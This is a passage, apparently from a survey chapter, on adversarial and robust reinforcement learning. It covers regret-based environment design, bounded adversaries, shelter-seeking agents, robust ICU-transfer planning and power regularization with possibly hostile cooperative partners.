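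The method takes a lot of computation because the program trains a separate agent on each proposed condition to test whether it is feasible. The program also generates the conditions at random and computes which mixture is hardest for the agent, rather than training the adversary to generate them. This approach may not work when the designer can vary dozens of parameters.

### Charging the agent only for avoidable loss

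Regret offers a way to discount impossible conditions without setting a threshold. The regret of a policy π under conditions θ is

max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ),

the gap between the best possible return and the return that π earns. If every policy fails, the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing.

Minimizing regret can lead the cyclist to a less cautious choice. If the bridge never freezes, taking the road wastes 5 minutes. If the chance of a fall is 20%, the bridge takes an average of 3 minutes longer than the road. A cyclist who must pick one route and wants the smallest worst-case regret therefore takes the bridge, while the max-min cyclist takes the road.

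Computing the best possible return is usually impractical, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner, the antagonist. In their method, PAIRED, the agent and the antagonist face the same environment, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the agent's. This reward is highest for tasks that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't. If quicker solutions earn higher returns, the easiest such task gives the adversary the largest reward, so the adversary tends to start with simple tasks and move to harder ones as the agent masters them.

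Dennis and colleagues tested this on navigation tasks in which the adversary placed the obstacles, the goal and the agent's starting point. The trained agents were then tested on mazes designed by a person. On one of these, called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, worst-case agents in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomization in none. On another, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. In the Hopper test, the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable even at full strength, and the agents coped better with changes in mass and friction than those trained against the ordinary adversary.

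Lanier and colleagues dispute how robust an agent becomes when trained with regret. In Lava World, the agent they trained this way had a lower return than FARR's agent in the worst feasible case. Dennis and colleagues had proved that minimizing the largest regret leads to success wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can achieve this and that any success scores well above any failure. The proof doesn't apply to Lava World, because finding the goal after 18 steps scores less there than jumping into the lava at once. Regret also directs training toward the tasks where better behavior would raise the return most, which aren't necessarily the hardest feasible ones.

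PAIRED also has weaknesses. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't keep training the agent. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that training can stall even when the adversary succeeds in maximizing regret. Some tasks leave regret that no policy can remove without raising it on other tasks. Once the agent has reduced regret on these tasks as far as it can, the adversary keeps choosing them, and the agent stops improving on the rest. Their method, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep learning on the remaining tasks.

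Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define "regret" differently, as the gap between a policy's value without an adversary and its value with one. Their adversary falsifies observations, which can't mislead an agent that always takes the same action. Such an agent has no regret, however little reward it earns. Minimizing this kind of regret can therefore encourage overcaution, and they acknowledge that one of their methods may lower returns when there is no adversary. To limit this loss, that method also considers the ordinary value of each action.

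In Hopper, an agent trained with another of their methods, the regret agent, earned almost the same undisturbed return as an agent trained with a version of ATLA. Under random observation errors, the regret agent earned 3415 and the ATLA agent 1564. In HalfCheetah, the regret agent earned less than the ATLA agent when undisturbed (4426 compared with 6289) but more under random errors (4387 compared with 3414).

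### Starting with a weak adversary

QARL, the method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, weakens the adversary by making its choices partly random. A temperature α sets how random they are. When one of two pushes is worth 1 point more to the adversary, it picks the better push about 52% of the time at α = 10 and 73% at α = 1, approaching 100% as α approaches zero.

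*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) used this approach to train a simulated four-legged robot to get past a moving obstacle, which acted as the adversary. The obstacle moved almost at random at first, and the program lowered the adversary's temperature only when the robot was performing well enough. In tests with one adversarial obstacle and two fixed ones, the robot scored 0.39 for robustness, compared with 0.13 after RARL. Robots trained with a fixed or randomly moving obstacle scored zero. The scores carry percent signs but are probably fractions, meaning 39% and 13%.

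Wu and colleagues found much less benefit from starting with a weak adversary. They compared QARL with RARL and with CAT, which strengthens the adversary on a schedule set by hand. They also tested their own method, RACER, which builds on QARL. The table gives average returns against a new adversary trained to exploit each finished agent.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
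|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 | 153 | 268 | 498 |
| CAT | 229 | 144 | 193 | 301 |
| QARL | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| RACER | 300 | 190 | 310 | 499 |

CAT did worse than RARL on every task, and QARL was clearly ahead only on Cheetah-Run. Even that lead is uncertain, because there were only five agents per method and their results varied widely, especially on Hopper-Stand. The obstacle task may have suited a gradual start better, since a skilled obstacle can completely block an agent that has just started training.

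RACER changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) grows as the agent gets closer to failure, for example as its torso sinks. The adversary then loses reward when the agent is about to fall, so it has less reason to keep pushing. Wu and colleagues recorded the walking robot's states during training and found that with this change its torso stayed higher and more upright and its speed was steadier. In a separate test, strengthening the attacks in risky states led to lower returns than leaving them unchanged. RACER also changes how the agent estimates values, and removing either change lowered its scores, so the gentler adversary accounts for only part of its lead over QARL.

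### What protection each limit gives up

These studies used different tasks and measures, so their scores don't show which limit reduces protection the least. But the limits leave the agent unprepared for different things.

| Limit on the adversary | What the agent practices less or not at all | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | Sudden shifts, such as a patch of ice | The speed limit L |
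| A charge for force | Strong pushes that add little damage for their size | A cap on force, and the size of any bonus |
| A feasibility threshold | Conditions in which even the best policy scores below λ | The threshold λ |
| Regret | Hard conditions in which better behavior gains little | The range of environments |
| Less reward near failure | Attacks on an agent that is already stumbling | Which states count as risky |
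| A weak start | Nothing, if the adversary reaches full strength | The final strength and when to increase it |

How much harm each limit does depends on the setting. A speed limit on the adversary suits a robot whose joints wear out over months better than one that walks outdoors in gusty wind. A feasibility threshold does little harm in the cabinet game, where nobody can open the locked door. It could do more harm when a storm prevents a delivery robot from finishing its round, because the robot would not have practiced saving part of the load.

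Starting the adversary weak is the only limit that can, in principle, end with full protection, but it doesn't help if the final adversary is too strong. Dennis and colleagues' Hopper adversary also started weak, and the agent's return still fell to zero once the adversary was as strong as the agent. QARL's rule would hold the adversary back at that point, so the agent would never face it at full strength.

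## Retreating to safe states and acting early

Limits on the adversary determine which hazards an agent practices against. If the agent can't remove those hazards, it can stay where they do little harm or act before they occur. A cyclist, for example, can take a detour around an icy bridge or leave home before the bridge freezes. Planning for the worst case can lead to either choice, even though the detour looks passive and the early start looks active.

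### Returning to a dark room

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, trained two policies that take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns reward only for predictable observations, and the Explore policy, its adversary, earns reward only for making the Control policy's observations surprising.

The program measures surprise with a statistical model of what the agent has observed so far in the episode. If the model gives an observation o the probability p(o), the Control policy's reward is log p(o). In a dark room that always looks the same, p(o) approaches 1 and the reward approaches its maximum of zero. A lamp that switches at random among four colors lowers the reward by log 4, or about 1.39, at every step, and ten such lamps lower it by 13.9. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of the reward the Control policy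 receives on its next turn.

The clearest behavior appeared in a small grid world with a dark room and a room full of changing colors. The agent starts each episode in the colorful room, with the door between the rooms open. The Control policy acts for the first 32 steps, the Explore policy for the next 32, and the Control policy again for the last 32. The door's position changes each episode, so the agent has to find it.

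At the start of training, the agent moved at random. The Control policy then learned to find the door and enter the dark room on its first turn. The Explore policy responded by going back to the colorful room and moving as far from the door as possible, which left the Control policy too little time to return. Finally, the Control policy learned to use its first turn both to retreat to the dark room and to restrict its adversary by locking the door, which made it harder for the Explore policy to get out.

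Fickinger and colleagues tracked these behaviors during training, so they observed the retreat directly instead of inferring it from scores. It is less certain how reliably the retreat appears, because they ran six random seeds for each method and plotted the best three. They also counted the rooms the agent visited and found that it reached all four over the course of training. But that count includes both policies' turns, so it is weak evidence of whether the Control policy stayed somewhere safe.

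### Shelter-seeking without an adversary

A reward for predictable observations favors a quiet room even if nobody is trying to disturb the agent. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) had already trained agents with this kind of reward and no learned adversary in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning).

In HauntedHouse, one of Berseth and colleagues' tasks, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room at the far end that they can't enter. With SMiRL's reward alone, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which were in different positions each time. The search exposed the agent to more surprise early in the episode and much less later. In other tasks, the agent dodged fireballs in a video game, and a simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace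 itself against the ground at the edge.

These behaviors are useful in these tasks because staying unharmed also keeps the agent's surroundings predictable. In a calm environment, an agent can earn the same reward by doing nothing, which researchers call the dark room problem. In the four-room test, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL agents stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

An adversary therefore isn't needed to explain the retreat to the dark room, which Fickinger and colleagues note a SMiRL agent can also learn. It also isn't needed to explain why agents in a similar grid world flipped a switch that stopped the colors from changing. In their measurements, SMiRL agents flipped it about as often as agents trained with the Explore policy. The agents trained with Explore flipped it more often only when the program cleared its record of past observations after each pair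 of turns, which also changed the reward.

The locked door is better evidence of the adversary's influence. Nothing forces a SMiRL agent out of the dark room once it enters, so it has little reason to lock the door.

Neither method gives the agent a task, so it loses nothing by hiding. An agent that earns reward by delivering parcels has to give up deliveries to hide. Like the planner in the yard, it should retreat only if the hazard puts more reward at risk than it would lose by retreating.

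### Fewer crashes in a driving simulator

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues gave their agent a task that discourages hiding. The agent drives a simulated racing car around an oval track and earns more reward the faster it moves along the road. It earns less if it strays from the middle, and loses 2.5 points if the car is damaged or stuck. After every ten steps by the agent, the adversary takes full control of the car for one step. The adversary joins only after 550,000 training steps, because an agent that faced it from the start couldn't earn any reward.

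The method also makes the agent avoid actions whose results are uncertain. Ten partly separate networks estimate the return Q(s, a) of each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates.

The adversary adds the variance to its own estimates instead of subtracting it, so it seeks out situations where the networks' estimates differ. High variance is an imperfect sign of danger, because the estimates may also differ in a harmless situation that was rare in training.

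The table shows the average penalty per episode for damage and getting stuck. Numbers closer to zero are better. All the agents except the first used ten networks.

| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no interference | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| No interference | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random interference, avoids variance | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
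| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, both players use variance | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

These figures aren't crash rates, because a penalty of −4.0 means that some episodes included more than one 2.5-point deduction. A penalty of −0.1 would mean one crash in 25 episodes if each crash led to a single deduction.

Avoiding variance barely helped agents that had trained with random interference when they faced a trained adversary. Training against an adversary reduced the penalty to −1.0, and using variance as well reduced it to −0.1. Using variance changed both the agent and the adversary, so the improvement could have come from a more cautious agent, a more dangerous adversary or both.

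The agent became safer, but it isn't clear whether it also became slower. Pan and colleagues plotted the reward for progress along the road but didn't discuss the car's speed. The progress reward doesn't show speed, because a damaged or stuck car earns none, so a slow car that stays on the road can outscore a fast one that hits a wall. The agent may have slowed down, kept closer to the middle of the road or corrected its steering sooner. Stopping altogether was probably not a good option, since a stationary car could count as stuck.

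### A separate policy for getting out of danger

A designer can also build the retreat into the system, as Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) do with AdvEx-RL in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first train an adversary to cause as many safety violations as possible, such as collisions with walls. They then train a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as it can and to prefer actions with a low estimated risk of future violations. A third policy learns the task separately.

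The adversary's own estimates serve as an alarm. Let Q_adv(s, a) be the violation cost that it expects to follow from action a in state s. When the task policy picks an action, the program checks whether

Q_adv(s, a) > T,

where T is a threshold that the designer sets for each environment. If so, the safety policy acts instead and moves the agent toward a nearby safe state. The task policy takes over again once its choices pass the check.

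Rahman and colleagues argue that moving away from the adversary's behavior lowers the chance of a violation. Their argument assumes that every state has at least one action leading to a safe neighboring state. A car already sliding toward a wall may have no such action, so the alarm has to come while the car can still reach a safe state.

AdvEx-RL was tested on three navigation tasks with random or worst-case interference in the agent's actions. The safety score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, or 100% if there is none. AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%, while most of the seven alternatives got much worse as interference increased. A combined score, which multiplies safety by how close the agent gets to its goal, stayed above 80%. The combined score should not exceed the safety score in the same test, so 75% is either a loose bound or comes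 from different conditions. Either way, the retreats didn't keep the agent far from its goal.

Switching between two policies could still trap the agent. The safety policy could move it away from a narrow gap and the task policy bring it back, over and over. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test episodes and found none. The fully pessimistic agents that Venkatesh and colleagues trained often wandered until time ran out, even with no adversary present. AdvEx-RL uses its safety policy only when the alarm goes off, although setting T too low could make the alarm go off all the time.

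### Moving patients before they deteriorate

Hospital patients can't avoid an illness they already have, so doctors must decide when to treat it. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies when to move patients from a general ward to the intensive care unit (ICU). Patients who deteriorate suddenly on the ward and need an emergency transfer tend to do badly. Transferring patients before they deteriorate may help, but it uses scarce beds for some who would have recovered anyway.

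Their model follows one patient at a time. The state is a severity score from 1 to 10, which the hospital updates every six hours. At each update, the planner can transfer the patient or wait. A transfer ends the decision problem. If the planner waits, the patient may move to any other score, recover and go home, die on the ward, or "crash", meaning they need an emergency transfer.

Grand-Clément and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 174,632 stays at 21 hospitals in Northern California, after excluding unsuitable records. They estimated that 47.6% of patients die after a crash, compared with 0.09% of those transferred early. These are simple averages, and the patients whom doctors transferred early may have differed from those who crashed, so part of the gap may not be due to the timing of the transfer.

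Grand-Clément and colleagues also assigned a reward to each outcome: 5,000 for recovery on the ward, 3,800 for recovery after an early transfer and 3,200 for recovery after a crash. Recovery in the ICU has a lower reward because it uses an ICU bed. The rewards for deaths range from 200 to 600. Averaged over survival and death, the reward is about 3,797 for an early transfer and about 1,867 for a crash.

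An early transfer is worth the same at every severity score, but waiting becomes less valuable as the score rises because sicker patients leave the ward sooner and with worse outcomes. Under assumptions that make this precise, the optimal policy is to transfer every patient whose score is at or above some threshold.

In the robust version, nature chooses the probabilities for patients who stay on the ward. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a patient will either recover or crash within the next six hours, with a crash probability c. Leaving aside the reward for the current period and the discounting, which are the same for both choices, waiting is worth

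5,000 − 3,133c,

and a transfer is worth 3,797. The two are equal when c is about 0.38. If the best estimate is 0.35, waiting is worth about 3,903 and the nominal planner waits. If the designer allows for values up to 0.40, waiting is worth only 3,747 in the worst case and the robust planner transfers the patient.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one. Their proof also implies that the robust planner uses the lowest threshold that is optimal under at least one model in the uncertainty set, so it acts as early as it would if the most pessimistic of those models were true.

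This result depends on what the designer treats as uncertain. In the example, Nature can make waiting more dangerous but can't change the outcome of a transfer. If the designer also allowed for a death rate of up to 5% after an early transfer, perhaps from ICU infections, the worst-case value of a transfer would fall to 3,620. The robust planner would then wait, even with a crash probability of 0.40.

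### Deaths and occupancy in a simulated hospital

With the rewards above, Grand-Clément and colleagues found a nominal threshold of 6 and a robust threshold of 5 for all three uncertainty sets they tried. In their hospital simulation, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 increases the share of patients transferred early to the ICU from 10.2% to 27.1%. Other rewards could lead to different thresholds.

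The simulation includes factors that the single-patient model leaves out, such as a limited number of ICU beds. If a patient needs emergency care when the ICU is full, the hospital sends the ICU patient closest to completing treatment back to the ward. Lower thresholds generally reduced deaths and raised ICU occupancy. Grand-Clément and colleagues plotted the death rate for each threshold but didn't state how much it changed between thresholds of 6 and 5.

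They did report how much damage small errors in the probabilities could do. For each threshold, they found the most harmful probabilities for the single-patient model and ran the hospital simulation with them. Deaths rose by 18% to 23% with the narrowest uncertainty set, depending on the threshold, and by 40% to 50% with the other two sets. Random errors were much less harmful. Across 20 random models drawn from within the 95% confidence intervals, the death rate never differed from the nominal one by more than 8.82%.

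Some of the worst cases went slightly beyond what the data supported. In one example from the narrowest set, 5 of the 130 probabilities fell outside their confidence intervals, and in an example from a wider set, 20 did. The third set allowed separate errors at every severity score, and its worst case made patients at every score less likely to recover and more likely to die. Grand-Clément and colleagues thought it unlikely that the errors would all go in the same direction.

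Robust planning can also favor fewer early transfers if the hospital's goal includes a limit on ICU occupancy. Suppose it wants the fewest deaths while keeping average occupancy below 72%. Using the nominal probabilities, the planner chooses a threshold of 5, but under the worst case in the narrowest set, occupancy at that threshold reaches 74.0%. A planner who requires the limit to hold even in that worst case chooses 6, which reduces early transfers and keeps occupancy to 71.9%.

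Grand-Clément and colleagues recommend transferring patients slightly more readily when the probabilities are uncertain. They also found that transferring about the sickest 10% early could reduce deaths without greatly increasing occupancy. The nominal threshold of 6 transfers roughly that share. Transferring 27.1% of patients early is a much larger commitment, and whether it is justified depends heavily on the assumed benefit of an early transfer.

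### Repairing a machine before it fails

The machine-replacement problem involves a similar choice. Repairing a worn machine costs something now, while waiting risks a larger cost later.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that worst-case planning leads to earlier repair in a machine-repair problem with four stages of wear, uncertain costs and known transition probabilities. A planner that minimizes only the average cost never repairs the machine, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. A planner that optimizes only for the worst tail of possible costs sometimes repairs it at stages 2 and 3 and always does at stage 4. Planners that weigh both fall in between, repairing more often as the tail gets more weight. The paper reports the policies directly, so the earlier repair isn't inferred from returns.

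Goyal and Grand-Clement studied an eight-stage version in which the transition probabilities are uncertain instead of the costs. The machine earns 20 per period while it works and nothing once it reaches the last stage. A normal repair earns 18 and a long one earns 10. Even small errors in the probabilities lowered the return of the nominal policy. But nature can change the transition probabilities for repairing as well as for waiting, so this drop doesn't show whether a robust planner would repair earlier.

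A learning agent can also go too far. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents to dislike variable returns and tested them on standard control tasks and a machine replacement problem. If X is the return, their agents maximize

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

which is close to the average of X plus β/2 times its variance when β is near zero. A negative β therefore penalizes variation, and a more negative β penalizes it more.

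Li and colleagues then calculated a guaranteed minimum performance for each policy when an adversary falsifies the agent's observations by a limited amount. As the penalty on variation grew, this minimum first rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to overly conservative policies. For a machine, overcaution could mean acting too often, such as by repairing equipment that would have kept working.

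### When worst-case planning favors action

The choice between waiting and acting can be written as a comparison. Let w and a be the nominal values of waiting and acting, and let L_w and L_a be how far each value could fall if nature chose the worst model. The nominal planner acts if a is greater than w. The worst-case planner acts if

a − L_a > w − L_w.

The worst-case planner sometimes avoids the option with the larger possible loss when the nominal planner would choose it. This can mean acting when the nominal planner would wait, or waiting when the nominal planner would act. If the difference between the two losses is too small to change the ranking of the options, both planners make the same choice.

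In the patient example, waiting could fall about 157 points below its nominal value, while a transfer could not fall below its own, so the robust planner became more active. When the designer also allowed for more deaths after a transfer, the possible loss from transferring rose to 177, and the planner went back to waiting. Death on the ward is the worst result of waiting, but its severity alone doesn't make the robust planner act differently from the nominal one. If the probability of death were known exactly, the nominal planner would already have counted it in full.

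The same comparison explains why the delivery robot takes a detour and the chatbot refuses, since no opponent can make either choice turn out worse. In Lava World, jumping into the lava was the better choice by this comparison because searching could lose even more.

Whether a planner acts early also depends on when the benefit arrives. Suppose a repair costs 5 now and prevents a certain loss of 20 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding that loss is worth about 7 today, so the nominal planner makes the repair. Under the contamination model with ε = 0.1, the effective discount factor falls to 0.81 and avoiding the loss is worth about 2.4. The robust planner skips the repair because nature may send the process to the worst state before the repair can prevent the loss.

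## Relying less on partners who might turn hostile

Working with partners often brings an agent a higher return than working alone, but the agent can suffer losses if a partner breaks down, falls under an attacker's control or starts to pursue a different goal. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of workers who can each make a whole product or form an assembly line. The line is faster, but it stops if any one worker does. Li and Dennis trained agents to weigh this kind of gain against the risk of depending on partners.

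### What one hostile action could cost

They measure exposure as the amount by which a partner could lower the agent's return with a single hostile action. Let Q(s, b) be the agent's expected return if the partner takes action b in state s and both then carry on as usual. The partner's one-step adversarial power over the agent is

power(s) = Q(s, usual action) − min over b of Q(s, b).

The partner's power depends only on how its actions differ in their effect on the agent. If the agent would lose 10 points whichever action the partner took, the partner has no power.

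The agent then maximizes

task return − λ × (sum of power over the steps of the run),

where the designer chooses the weight λ. The attack-defense game, which lasts only one step, shows the effect. The agent can choose an exposed action, X, or a guarded one, Y. The partner can attack by playing Z, though it then earns nothing itself.

| Agent's action | Return if the partner plays X or Y | Return if the partner attacks | Partner's power | Penalized return |
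|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (exposed) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3λ |
| Y (guarded) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two penalized returns are equal at λ = 1/3, and above that the agent guards itself. A max-min agent would always choose Y.

A larger version has five useful actions, from one that normally earns 3 but loses 2 under attack to one that earns 1 either way. As λ rises, the agent switches from the action that normally earns 3 to one that normally earns 2.5 at λ = 0.2, then 2 at 0.4, and 1.5 at about 0.67. An agent can therefore give up some return for partial protection, which a max-min objective doesn't allow.

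### The penalty as an occasional adversary

One can also read λ as the probability that the partner attacks. The exposed action then earns 3 with probability 1 − λ and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3 − 3λ, while the guarded action still earns 2. In this game, penalizing power and training against an occasional attacker therefore lead to the same choice.

Li and Dennis extend the idea to games with T steps. With probability p, an adversary takes control of the partner for one randomly chosen step, and the partner then goes back to its usual policy. An attack at step t lowers the agent's return by the power at that step, so the expected return is

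task return − (p / T) × (sum of power over the run).

By their theorem, this game and the penalized objective are equivalent when p = λ. The proof weights each step by λ/T, which corresponds to a penalty on the average power per step, but their objective penalizes the sum, which is T times larger. The difference disappears in a one-step game, but in a long run the same λ imposes a much heavier penalty than the theorem implies.

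The theorem is useful because two agents that learn together affect each other's penalties. Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, doesn't directly cover payoffs with these penalties, but it does cover the game with the adversary. Li and Dennis use this to prove that an equilibrium also exists under the penalized objective.

They also require the agent to limit power in every state, including states reachable only through a hostile action. In the theorem's game, the adversary attacks at most once, so an agent that considered power only from the start of the run would trust its partner completely after the first attack. It might then join an assembly line with a partner that had just sabotaged it.

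### Injecting attacks or subtracting a penalty

Li and Dennis propose two training methods. In one, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), an adversary chooses the partner's action with probability λ at each training step. This resembles the takeover version of action-robust training, except that the adversary controls the partner's action instead of the agent's. With λ = 0.25, the adversary makes about 26 hostile moves in a run of 105 steps, so the agent trains with a far more hostile partner than the one in the theorem.

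Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) changes the agent's reward rather than the partner's behavior. At each step, it simulates the partner's actual action and the most harmful one, estimates the later return in each case with a neural network, and subtracts λ times the difference from the agent's reward. This requires a simulator that can go back to the same state and try a different action. In both methods, another network learns which of the partner's actions does the most harm.

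Both methods found the best action in the larger attack-defense game for the values of λ that Li and Dennis tried.

### Two cooks and three pots

The main experiments use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soups together. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes, and neither cook can take an ingredient out of a pot. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot farther away.

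In 105 steps, the cooks can make nine soups if one uses the middle pot and the other a private pot, eight if both use private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the middle pot. In the nine-soup plan, though, the tomato cook walks past the middle pot on the way to its own and could ruin the onion cook's soup by dropping in a tomato.

The table gives the results for λ = 0.25, averaged over five training runs.

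| Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The total of 217 is power summed over 105 steps, so a hostile action would have lost the first agent about 2 points at an average step. PRIM reduced this loss to about 0.8. Li and Dennis favor PRIM because its training data are less noisy, but its advantage here is uncertain. SBPR did slightly better for the second agent, and its result for the first varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40.

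Li and Dennis don't describe the trained agents' routes, so we can only infer the change in behavior from the scores. Task reward fell by about a tenth, close to the one soup in nine that the cooks would lose by moving to private pots. Some power remained, probably because the cooks share all rewards, so a hostile cook can still lower its partner's return by wasting time at its own pot.

If the agents did move to private pots, they neutralized the adversary only in a limited sense. The tomato cook can still drop a tomato into the middle pot, but there is no soup there to ruin. Working separately reduces the partner's influence over the agent's reward without disabling the partner or restricting its actions. The agent also makes less soup in every run, which is overcautious if the partner is reliable.

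One-step power also doesn't capture some kinds of dependence. A worker on an assembly line may cause only a brief delay by making one wrong move, but can stop production by walking out. The measure includes the delay but not the walkout, so it is best suited to irreversible harm from a single action. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work.

### Why rare explosions teach poorly

A second kitchen makes the harm much worse. Mixing the two ingredients now causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points, and λ is 0.0001.

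| Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

SBPR changed which agent was more exposed, but the combined power was almost the same as with no protection. At 100,000 points per explosion, that power equals nearly four steps per run at which one agent could have blown up the other's soup. PRIM removed this exposure, losing about as much task reward as it did in the first kitchen.

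Both methods assign the same average penalty to an exposed step, 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 points. PRIM subtracts 10 points at every exposed step, while SBPR subtracts 100,000 points at about one exposed step in 10,000 and nothing at the rest. The standard deviation of SBPR's penalty is therefore about 1,000 points per exposed step, a hundred times its average. An agent would need about 10,000 exposed steps just to reduce the error in its estimate of the average penalty to 10 points, the size of the penalty being estimated. Most practice batches contain no explosion, so the agent learns from them that the middle pot is safe.

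Making the adversary more effective from the start didn't solve the problem. Li and Dennis tried a version of SBPR in which the hostile partner always used whatever was in front of it, the action that causes explosions. Power fell to about 200, but task reward also fell, to 65.5. Ordinary SBPR depends on the adversary being ineffective at first, which gives the agents time to learn to cook before the explosions begin.

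With some training settings, SBPR's agents settled on the assembly line, which avoids explosions but makes fewer soups. So limiting a partner's power can mean working together, if that arrangement leaves the partner the fewest chances to do serious harm.

### Working apart without any threat

Agents that never trained against an adversary may also ignore their partners. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied four kinds of Overcooked agents that had trained for task reward with varied partners and no adversary. They counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other, such as when one leaves an onion on a counter and the other puts it in a soup.

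In a kitchen where each player could cook alone, two of the four kinds of agent both earned a reward of 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but one averaged 10.2 useful exchanges per run and the other 1.8. With human partners in that kitchen, all four kinds averaged fewer than two exchanges and failed to respond to 70% to 98% of those that people tried to start. In a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone, that share fell to about 40%, and the averages rose to between 7 and 12 exchanges.

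Working separately is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to guard against its partner. Li and Dennis avoid this problem by comparing their agents with a baseline trained on task reward alone. But in that baseline's best plan, each cook already makes whole soups, so their agents had little cooperation to give up. The agents probably gave up a convenient pot that the partner could reach.

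### When the agent can't work alone

Withdrawing is a poor option in tasks that need more than one agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer et al., 2025) uses a game in which two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same color. An unrestricted adversary learned to collect no coins, and the agent trained against it scored zero throughout and did no better with the other test partners. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a similar problem with "grim trigger" teammates, which stop cooperating for good after a wrong move. The agent rarely earned a positive reward with them, so it had little to learn from.

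Lauffer and colleagues therefore required the adversary's policy to be the best reply to at least one possible partner. The adversary may be awkward to work with, but it can't sabotage the game for its own sake. An agent trained this way scored 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of restricted attacker, compared with 0.16 and 0.96 for an agent trained only with copies of itself. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead lets the adversary choose only among partners that a model trained on cooperative play can produce.

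A partner can do great damage without being hostile. Lauffer and colleagues found that, in a cramped kitchen, an agent that earned 240 with a copy of itself earned only 4.6 with a partner that would only walk counterclockwise. The agent relied on everyone going clockwise, so the two blocked each other.

Some robust agents respond to disruption by cooperating more actively. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained teams for battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their adversary split each team into two groups, hid the groups from each other and sometimes replaced a group's actions with ones largely unrelated to what the other group was doing. The trained teams won about 88% of battles in two scenarios even with one randomly chosen unit disabled.

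Lee and colleagues also examined how the units moved. When one soldier became vulnerable, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. When the adversary drove the team's medical unit away, injured soldiers went to it for healing and then returned to the fight. The paper reports that such behavior rarely appears after standard training. These are selected episodes, so they don't show how often the behavior occurred, but the cooking experiments lack direct observations of this kind.

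The soldiers probably behaved differently from the cooks for two reasons. First, a soldier needs teammates to win the battle, while a cook can make soup alone. Second, Lee and colleagues trained their teams against an adversary that cut the links between teammates, so the agents could gain by restoring them, whereas PRIM penalizes a partner's power even if the partner never misuses it.

An agent can also keep cooperating but react less to what its partners do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduced MIR3, a method that needs no adversary in training. It penalizes agents according to how strongly their actions depend on what they have seen and done so far. In a StarCraft battle with one hostile teammate, some ordinary agents followed that teammate forward without shooting and died. MIR3 agents did not follow and kept concentrating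 their fire on one enemy at a time, which requires teamwork.

In another test, ten small physical robots had to gather in one place. Those trained with MIR3 earned 14% more reward than those trained with the best alternative, and the hostile robots didn't mislead them. The strength of the penalty matters a great deal, though. In one StarCraft task, penalty weights up to 0.0005 slightly improved ordinary teamwork, but agents trained with larger weights did badly with or without a hostile teammate.

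### Guarding only against partners who misbehave

The cooks give something up for their protection even if the partner never misbehaves. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, trained agents to defend themselves only when someone takes more than a fair share. At each of 100 steps, six agents choose whether to claim a single unit of a resource or yield it. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, they waste a fraction c and split the rest. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has the least.
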